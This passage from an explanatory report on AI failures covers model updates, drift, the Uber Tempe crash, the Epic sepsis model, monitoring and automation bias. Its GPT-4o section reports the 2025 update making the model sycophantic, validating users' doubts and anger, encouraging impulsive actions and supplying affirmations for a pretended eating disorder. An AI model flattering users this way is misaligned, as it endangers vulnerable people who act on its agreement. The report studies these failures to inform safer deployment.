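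Compatibility is also not always desirable. The care-programme algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness needed an update that would change many of its decisions. A fairer model would have appeared to make new errors if it had been evaluated against recorded costs.

### Tesla's false braking in 2021

On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software over the air to cars in the early-access programme for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Beta). According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the update disrupted communication between two onboard chips when a car woke from a standby mode in which one chip had been asleep. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently than they should have. As a result, the car could miscalculate the velocities of nearby vehicles, which could set off a collision warning or automatic emergency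 braking. If the car braked for no reason, a car behind could run into it.

Customers began to report false warnings and braking the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On affected cars, it turned off the warnings and emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault and wrote a fix by that evening, tested it overnight and began releasing it on Monday morning. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to recall the software on 11,728 cars. It had received 39 reports that were or might be related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

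Testing the neural networks alone would probably not have revealed this fault, because it arose from how the car woke up. The emergency response also left some drivers temporarily without a feature meant to prevent crashes. It helped that false braking is hard to overlook. The car sounded a chime and displayed a message, so drivers knew what to report. A missed sepsis alert is harder to notice, because staff have nothing to report until the patient gets worse.

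### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model excessively agreeable. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

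This could lead to harm if someone in distress took the model's agreement as a reason to act. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. Nobody was hurt in this case, but 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so some people who really were ill may well have received similar replies.

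OpenAI mentioned no injuries in its two statements. This is less reassuring than Tesla's report of no known crashes, because a collision leaves physical evidence, while a worsening illness is hard to trace to a conversation.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI completed the reversal about five days after the release began, while Tesla took less than two days to start sending out its correction.

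Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Part of the problem was that users' approval counted both in training and in the trial, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in the trial.

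### Updates behind an interface

OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little information, and promised to announce even subtle changes and describe known limitations.

A deployer that builds a product on another company's model can have the same problem. Suppose an employment agency sends CVs to a provider's model, which summarises them. The provider could replace the model overnight without changing its name or interface. The agency's own software would be the same, so its staff would have no reason to repeat the tests they ran when they bought the service. If the new model tended to omit the explanations for career breaks that the old one had included, more women might lose placements before anyone noticed.

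The agency can ask for a contract term that requires notice of model changes, and it can record which version produced each summary. If the provider offers dated versions, the agency can also stay on one until it has tested the next. Waiting only postpones the problem, because providers eventually withdraw old versions. It also leaves the agency with the old version's faults in the meantime.

Whatever the contract says, the agency should keep a set of test CVs and run them regularly. If an update breaks 5% of the cases that used to work, a random sample of 59 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one broken case. If it breaks 1%, the agency needs about 300 for the same chance. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so the agency should run each case several times before concluding that an update caused a change.

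### Regression tests, staged release and rollback

In software engineering, a regression test checks whether a new version still does what the old one did correctly. For the example alert, the provider would run both versions on the same patient records and list every patient with sepsis whom only the old version detected. Clinicians should read that list, because missing 40 unrelated, mild cases is less worrying than missing 40 older patients without a fever. If most of the newly missed patients belong to one group, the update has also made the alert less fair.

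Staged release means giving the new version to a few users first. Tesla's update went only to its early-access drivers, which limited how many people could be hurt. OpenAI also tried its update on a small group, but measured the wrong thing. A small trial can also miss rare failures. The example alert has about three new misses a month across the hospital. On a ward with a tenth of the patients, there would be one roughly every three months, so a first month without any would be little evidence that the update is safe.

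It would be better to run the new version silently across the whole hospital while staff continue to use the old one. That exposes nobody to the new errors, and the provider can study every disagreement between the two versions. But it can't show how staff will behave once they depend on the new version.

The hospital should also decide in advance what would make it go back to the old version. It might switch back if, in any month, at least two patients whom the old version would have flagged get treatment late. With 28 such patients a year arriving at random, this would happen in about two months out of three, so the hospital would probably notice the problem quickly. To apply the rule, the hospital has to keep the old version running in the background.

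Rolling back an update has its own risks. If staff have stopped watching for the 80 patients whom only the new version detects, the old version will miss those patients again, and staff may now miss them too. The hospital needs to announce a rollback as clearly as it announces an update.

### Change control plans in the United States

US manufacturers generally need new authorisation from the FDA before they make a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement could make frequent retraining impractical. If a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, the FDA instead reviews specific future changes when it authorises the device, and the manufacturer can later make them without a new application.

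FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, both separately and together

The FDA reissued this non-binding guidance in August 2025. Its topics include what a plan must contain and when a change still needs a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

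The protocol sets the pass mark in advance. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the update. The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could accumulate. If each update could lose two percentage points of sensitivity from the previous version, five updates could lower the example alert's sensitivity from 80% to 70% without any of them failing.

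One of the FDA's hypothetical cases resembles the example alert. A manufacturer wants to retrain software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable, so that it raises fewer false alarms. Its plan requires a significant reduction in false alarms, with sensitivity no more than a set margin below the original. If the retrained model meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it, update the labelling and inform users. If the model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer must submit a new application to advertise that.

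Average sensitivity is a weak criterion for this purpose. The new version of the example alert would pass easily, at 84% against 80%, even though it leads to more late treatments. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers about high-risk subgroups, how they will inform users, whether users can decline an update, and the criteria for reverting to an earlier version. Answering those questions could reveal the problem, but a limit on new errors would address it directly. For example, a manufacturer's plan could require a minimum compatibility score among patients who have the condition.

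A plan can also allow different changes at different hospitals to suit local patients. This may improve accuracy at each site, but a nurse who works at two hospitals would have to remember two sets of weaknesses for products with the same name.

### Retraining, continuous learning and concept improvement

ISO/TS 24971-2, a specification on machine-learning medical devices, covers the period after a device goes on sale. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a certification organisation, notes that the specification treats concept improvement, retraining and continuous learning as separate options that affect risk differently.

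In the final draft, ISO distinguishes planned retraining on a collection of patient data from continuous learning, in which the model changes with each new patient's data. It also describes "concept development" as the stage that produces the model, the training algorithm and the criteria for accepting the device. Concept improvement presumably means returning to that stage and changing the design.

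| Option | In the example alert | Main difficulty for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A new version each year, trained on recent records | Finding the new errors before release |
| Continuous learning | A model that changes slightly with every patient | There is no fixed version to test or restore |
| Concept improvement | A redesigned model that also reads nurses' notes | Old tests and acceptance criteria may no longer fit |

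Continuous learning makes new errors especially hard to see. If the model loses 0.1% of its remaining original successes each day and never regains them, daily compatibility is 99.9%, but after a year the model fails in about 31% of the cases it originally got right. Real losses would probably be smaller, since a model may recover some cases as it loses others. To measure the actual loss, the provider would have to save copies at intervals and compare the current model with the original as well as with yesterday's. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what automatic updates can change.

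According to NSF, the ISO specification calls for the manufacturer's risk management plan to define what triggers retraining or a rollback where performance after release matters to safety. The plan should also cover version tracking for the device, model, training data and test data, and set how often to check for drift, which can make a model worse even without an update. Without version records, a hospital that saw more late treatments in March might not be able to tell whether the model had changed in February.

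NSF's main criticism is that the specification identifies what to worry about but rarely explains how much to worry or how to measure the problem. It mentions drift thresholds and sample sizes but doesn't develop them, so the provider of the example alert would still have to decide how many new misses are too many. The specification also excludes language models and generative AI, but NSF finds it unclear how this exclusion applies to hybrid devices, such as a language model that can only choose from a fixed list of diagnoses. The manufacturer of such a device would have to decide whether the specification applies and justify the decision in its risk file.

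## How sudden performance drops injure people and disrupt equipment

A model can start to fail even if nobody has updated it. Such failures follow three patterns:

- The model meets an unusual input and gets it wrong. The weakness was there from the start, so average performance doesn't change.
- The surroundings change abruptly, for instance when a hospital installs a new sensor, a laboratory switches to a different unit or a new group of patients arrives. Many cases then go wrong at once.
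- Performance declines slowly until it passes a limit, such as the lowest sensitivity a hospital will accept.

The three differ in how much warning they give, and therefore in which safeguards can help, though all of them may look sudden to the person who gets hurt.

### A pedestrian death in Tempe, Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo that was driving itself, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

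| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
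| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second block on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | The block ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

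The sensors worked, and the software detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they met such people routinely. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times without anyone fixing the weakness.

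Uber had added the one-second block because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow gradually, even though a slower impact is less likely to kill. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the system's limit, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 18 and 35 mph. The result depends on how quickly the brakes could reach full force, which the software also restricted.

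The operator received no signal that the block had begun. She had been looking down towards the centre console for about five seconds and looked up roughly one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Several other safeguards could have helped, but Uber had removed them, weakened them or never installed them.

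| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking after a change of classification | Earlier positions discarded | Earlier positions kept |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Blocked for one second, and never used only to soften an impact | Immediate |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Off in self-driving mode | On |
| Second person in the car | Removed in autumn 2017 | Restored |
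| Checks on the operator's attention | Infrequent reviews of video | A camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |
| Top speed in testing | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber turned off Volvo's braking system because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. But Uber didn't replace everything it had turned off. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about the top speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians.

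The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired, and weak state oversight. The main problem was that one person's attention had become the only protection against errors that everyone expected a test system to make. An assessor could have spotted this before the crash without predicting who would make a mistake.

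### Data drift and concept drift

Uber's car failed in a situation that its designers had not planned for. A model can also fail because its surroundings no longer resemble those it learned from. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use, and drift is a shift that develops over time.

Data drift is a change in a model's inputs, while concept drift is a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome the model predicts. If x is a patient's record and y is whether the patient has sepsis, data drift changes P(x), which is how often each kind of record occurs, and concept drift changes P(y | x), which is the probability of sepsis given a particular record. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of a new laboratory instrument that shifts test values for data drift, and of updated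 treatment guidelines that alter the link between predictors and outcomes for concept drift.

A model's inputs and their relationship to the outcome it predicts often change together. For example, if a new instrument reads 10% too high, the inputs change, and so does their relationship to the outcome, because a result of 2.2 now means what 2.0 used to mean.

A policy change can have the same effect. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a hypothetical sepsis model that learns from doctors' orders for lactate, a blood test they request when worried about a patient. If the hospital starts ordering the test more routinely, an order is no longer much of a warning sign. Suppose 30% of tested patients used to have sepsis and now 10% do. A model that relies on the order will overestimate the risk for many tested patients, even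 though every record is accurate.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic had built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

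In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model's ranking score was only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

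Doctors recognised many of the 1,709 patients the model missed, so that figure is not a count of injuries. The more useful figure for tracing harm is the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, because they were the ones an alert might have helped.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. The researchers didn't follow the model over time, so their result is evidence that it fit one hospital poorly, not that its performance declined.

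*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's ranking scores in outside tests at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to a nine-hospital comparison described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

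Epic released a redesigned version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its ranking score was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version.

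Results still varied widely between sites. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to detect 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients. False alarms also remained common. If every qualifying score triggered an alert, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model can't score patients reliably in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

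The study didn't measure whether the new version saves lives. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version for real-time prediction in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Sepsis alerts during the first COVID-19 wave

The original Epic model's patients also changed abruptly when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. At those rates, a nurse with five patients would have gone from about one alert every two days to about one a day.

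The study didn't measure accuracy, so the model may not have become worse at recognising sepsis. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker. But even a correct alert takes up a nurse's time, and hospitals had designed their response mainly for bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. This saved nurses time but also stopped any correct warnings.

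### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated what happens when nobody retrains a model. They used 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and four standard types of model, which gave 128 combinations. For each one, they ran 20,000 trials in which they trained a model on a year of data and then tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. They measured ageing as a ratio:

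relative error = mean squared error at the later date ÷ mean squared error when the model was new

A value of 2 means the error has doubled. Performance declined in 91% of the combinations. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, even though the researchers had chosen data without abrupt changes. On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simpler linear model remained accurate. In other cases, the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew, and an assessor who looked only at the typical error would have missed that growth.

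Vela and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the data over time, and argue that it can't fully explain model ageing because some models perform well despite it and others don't. The comparison of two models on the same weather data supports this. The 91% figure is easy to misuse because it comes from simulations in which nobody adjusted the models as a careful operator might. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that the figure doesn't estimate how many AI tools in pathology will get worse.

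*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* found a smaller decline when it applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in the earlier period.

A slow decline can also cause serious harm. Suppose the example alert's sensitivity falls from 80% by one percentage point a year, and the hospital will act when it reaches 75%, after five years. Compared with a new alert, it misses 10 more patients in the first year, 20 in the second and 50 in the fifth, for a total of 150 over the five years. If staff catch 70% of them, the other 45 get treatment late and four or five suffer serious harm. The hospital would struggle to detect a one-point drop from one year to the next,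 because with 1,000 cases a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. As with successive updates, it needs to compare each year with the first.

### AI in industrial equipment

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment in places such as factories, power stations and waterworks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries, covers the use of AI in these systems.

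The guidance describes how a poor model can cause physical harm. Models can become less accurate when a production process changes, and good sensor data is hard to collect across a large site. False alarms can cause needless shutdowns or distract operators so that they make mistakes. Wrong information can create unsafe operating conditions, damage equipment or halt production.

In a hypothetical case, a factory uses a model to decide how much cooling water to pump through a large compressor. A technician fits a new temperature sensor that reads 8°C too low, so when the compressor is at 88°C, the model receives a reading of 80°C. To save energy, the model lowers the pump's set point, the flow that the controller tries to maintain. The compressor gets hotter while the control screen shows a normal temperature. Eventually a bearing seizes and production stops, and anyone nearby could be hurt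 if a part breaks loose.

If the sensor read 8°C too high instead, a monitoring model might raise an alarm about a healthy machine, and the operator would shut it down for an inspection. This protects the compressor but stops production for the morning. After several such shutdowns, the operator may start to ignore the alarm.

A simple thermostat that stops the compressor at 95°C would prevent most of the damage, but only if it has its own sensor. If it shared the faulty one, it would not act until the true temperature reached 103°C. CISA similarly advises training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own senses. It also urges caution with models that control equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions"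 in these settings.

The guidance includes a fictional assessment that leaves out an important harm. In it, a company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that the company might replace equipment too early. But the model could also miss a failing generator, which might then break down and leave customers without power.

### A sudden drop in the example alert

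Suppose the hospital's laboratory installs new software overnight, and lactate results start arriving in a field that the example alert doesn't read. The model treats a missing result as normal, so its sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. No error message appears, and the pagers still go off several times a day.

At that rate, the alert would miss 600 of the 1,000 patients with sepsis each year instead of 200. If staff catch 70% of the extra 400, and late treatment seriously harms 10% of the rest, then

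extra serious harms = 400 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 12 a year, or about 0.033 a day

Each month that nobody notices the problem therefore leads to about one extra serious harm. The number could easily be higher. If staff are as unpractised at spotting these 400 patients as they were at spotting the new misses after the update, and catch only 30% of them, there would be 28 extra serious harms a year, or more than two a month.

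### How long a drop can go unnoticed

The hospital could notice the drop in several ways, some much faster than others. A drift monitor, which compares recent inputs with earlier ones, would show that the share of records without a lactate result had jumped to 100%, and the hospital could know by the next day.

Counting alerts works less well. If the alert also goes off for 10% of the 19,000 patients without sepsis, the weekly total falls from about 52 to 44. Chance alone moves the total by about seven in a typical week, so the drop is hard to see. Investigating whenever the total is 37 or lower would cause about one false alarm a year and take about six weeks on average to catch the drop.

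Confirmed diagnoses show the drop much more clearly. In a typical week, about 19 patients have sepsis. The alert normally flags 15 of them, and about eight after the drop. But if the hospital needs four weeks to confirm diagnoses, it won't have the first week's results until five weeks after the fault began.

| What the hospital checks | Likely delay | Extra serious harms by then |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | 1 day | 0.03 |
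| Confirmed sepsis cases | 5 weeks | 1.2 |
| Weekly number of alerts | 6 weeks | 1.4 |
| Performance once a quarter | Up to 13 weeks | 3.0 |

*SMART*, a proposal for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan with quarterly reviews, and revalidation if the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10% or the ranking score falls below 0.72. Quarterly reviews may be frequent enough to catch a slow decline, but not a broken data feed.

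Drift monitors are fast, but they can miss concept drift when the inputs look the same as before, and they might not have caught the abrupt failures that Vela and colleagues found in steady data. They also raise false alarms. A hospital that checks 50 inputs a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, will get one about every two days, and staff will soon stop investigating. Cutting that chance to 0.1% reduces false alarms to about one every 20 days, but the monitor will then miss smaller changes.

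Even confirmed outcomes can mislead, because staff act on the alerts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how treatment can prevent the event that a model predicted. Suppose the example alert correctly flags 100 patients, and early antibiotics stop 20 of them from meeting the definition of sepsis. The records will then show 20 false alarms. A hospital could conclude that a useful alert was getting worse, or retrain the model to ignore patients like those 20.

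Monitoring is even harder if nobody checks the cases a model has cleared. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the scans that AI has reported as normal. The hospital could likewise review a random sample of patients the alert hasn't flagged. Among 100 of these patients, reviewers would expect to find about one case of sepsis before the drop and three or four after it. Reviewing 100 records a week is a lot of work, but the hospital doesn't need to know in advance what might go wrong.

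Many organisations do much less than this. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring in radiology often relies on informal user feedback, occasional audits and reports of adverse events. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included plans for surveillance after deployment.

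### Safe fallback states

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance. Crossing one could trigger an investigation or, if safety is at risk, a temporary suspension. Before suspending a model, an organisation needs a fallback state, a way of working that keeps people reasonably safe without the model.

Switching the model off isn't always safe. With the example alert off, staff would have to find all 1,000 patients with sepsis themselves. If they caught 70%, 300 would get treatment late and 30 would suffer serious harm. The faulty alert, with a sensitivity of 40%, leads to 18 serious harms a year. Staff would probably catch more than 70% of the full group, since it includes the obvious cases, but switching the alert off would reduce serious harm only if they caught more than 82%.

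A better fallback would be to keep the alert running, tell staff that for now the lack of an alert doesn't mean a patient is free of sepsis, and have nurses check every patient against a short list of sepsis signs every four hours. The hospital should decide in advance who would do these checks, because the fault may appear on a night when nobody is free.

Machines can often stop when performance drops, but stopping may also be dangerous. A car that halts in a fast lane can cause a crash, and a pump that shuts down may leave other equipment without cooling. CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and to plan how to bypass a failed model. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. If a factory's fallback is manual control, its staff should therefore practise it regularly, including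 on the night shift.

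## How opacity lets errors reach people

A system is opaque to anyone who can't find out how it reaches its outputs. Opacity seldom causes an error. If the example alert misses a patient, it would have missed her even if her doctor could follow every step of its calculation. But most safeguards rely on somebody noticing that an output is wrong, which is harder for people who don't know how the system produced it. Developers may overlook a fault, operators may be unable to judge an output, the people affected may have no way to contest a decision, and investigators may never find out what went wrong.

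### Unreadable models and withheld workings

Some models are opaque to everyone. A neural network may have millions of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026), even experts who inspect such a model may be unable to explain how the training data produced its weights or why a particular input leads to a particular output.

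Other systems are opaque because someone withholds their workings. A vendor may treat its scoring formula as a trade secret, or a public agency may leave the reasons for a decision out of the letter announcing it. Even a simple table of points is as opaque as a neural network to a job-seeker who never sees the table.

Disclosure can help when a provider is withholding how its model works, but a nurse couldn't tell from a neural network's published weights why it missed her patient. A readable model also doesn't help the people it scores if the provider keeps it secret.

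### Faults that developers can't see

*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* points out that it is hard to understand how a very complex model makes decisions, which makes the faulty part hard to find. With a simple model, a person can check each feature and remove any that has no causal link to the result.

Suppose the example alert, like the hypothetical sepsis model described earlier, has learned to rely on doctors' orders for lactate tests. In a points-based model, the developers would see an entry such as "lactate test ordered: 3 points", and a clinician could object that the score partly measures what doctors already suspect. In a neural network, that reliance could be spread over thousands of weights.

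Developers can look for this without reading the weights, for example by deleting lactate orders from the test records and measuring how far sensitivity falls. But this kind of test finds only the problems someone thought to test for. Explanation tools, which estimate what influenced a model's output, can help, though not reliably. Hatherley and colleagues cite one study in which the tools could miss a model's reliance on a misleading pattern, and another in which they produced reassuring explanations for untrained models.

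### When staff trust a silent alert

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, or relying too much on a system's output. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Errors of omission matter most for the example alert. Staff who don't know which patients it tends to miss may, after some quiet months, start to assume that a patient without an alert is fine. If they then catch 50% of the cases the alert misses instead of 70%, serious harms rise from six to ten a year, as in the earlier calculation, although the model hasn't changed. The provider would have to raise the model's sensitivity from 80% to 88% to get back to six by improving the model alone.

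The staff have some reason to relax when the alert stays silent for a typical patient. If the alert goes off for 10% of patients without sepsis, it stays silent for 17,300 patients a year, and only 200 of them (1.2%) have sepsis. Silence is weaker evidence against sepsis in a patient who already looks ill, and the staff may not have the facts they need to tell how much weaker.

Suppose a nurse estimates a 40% chance of sepsis from a patient's symptoms alone, and the alert detects 85% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, as in the earlier example of unequal injury. If the alert's misses are unrelated to the symptoms she sees, the absence of an alert should lower her estimate to 10% for a patient in group A but only to 23% for one in group B. A nurse who knows only the overall detection rate of 80% would estimate 13% for both, and might not order a blood test that the patient in group B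 needs.

Opacity may not explain all four extra harms, because people also relax around reliable equipment they understand. If staff caught 60% of the missed cases after the hospital told them about the alert's weak spots, the hospital could expect eight serious harms a year, which would suggest that opacity accounts for two of the four extra harms.

### Experiments on missing and withheld advice

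The closest real parallel is a prescribing experiment by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine simulated patients. Each patient's list contained one clearly unsafe medicine. The students missed it 49.1% of the time with no alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% when the alert system failed to flag it.

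The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should check everything in a built-in drug reference. But they didn't say which kinds of error the system looked for, so the students couldn't know which errors the absence of an alert was supposed to rule out. Since no group received that information, the experiment can't show how much it would have helped. The faulty system also raised a false alert about a safe medicine each time, and some students may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking.

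Such alerts can still be worth having. At these rates, if a system flagged more than about 41% of the unsafe medicines, fewer would go unnoticed than without it.

Withholding a model's prediction when it is likely to be wrong, and telling the user so, might seem safer than showing it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. The table covers the conditions for which the model's predictions were wrong, except for a few correct ones included to make the filter realistic.

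| What the clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model "defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did with no AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have read it as a negative result anyway. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by only two among those who had. This suggests that training could help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

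### A biased model with and without explanations

If people struggle to judge an output, an obvious remedy is to show them the basis for it. Sarah Jabbour and other University of Michigan researchers tested this in an earlier experiment, published in JAMA in 2023. The university describes the experiment in Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, first in two cases without AI and then in six with it. In three of the six AI cases, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased, for instance to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Without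 AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Accuracy barely recovered even though some heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in older patients. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of participants hadn't known a model could be systematically biased, so many may not have been looking for signs of bias.

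The researchers concluded that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect with the biased model runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A modest benefit is therefore possible, though heatmaps like these are unlikely to have undone the whole loss.

### Newer experiments on human oversight

In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The European Commission's summary of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. One likely reason is that a single biased decision looks like any other, as with the CV screening tool.

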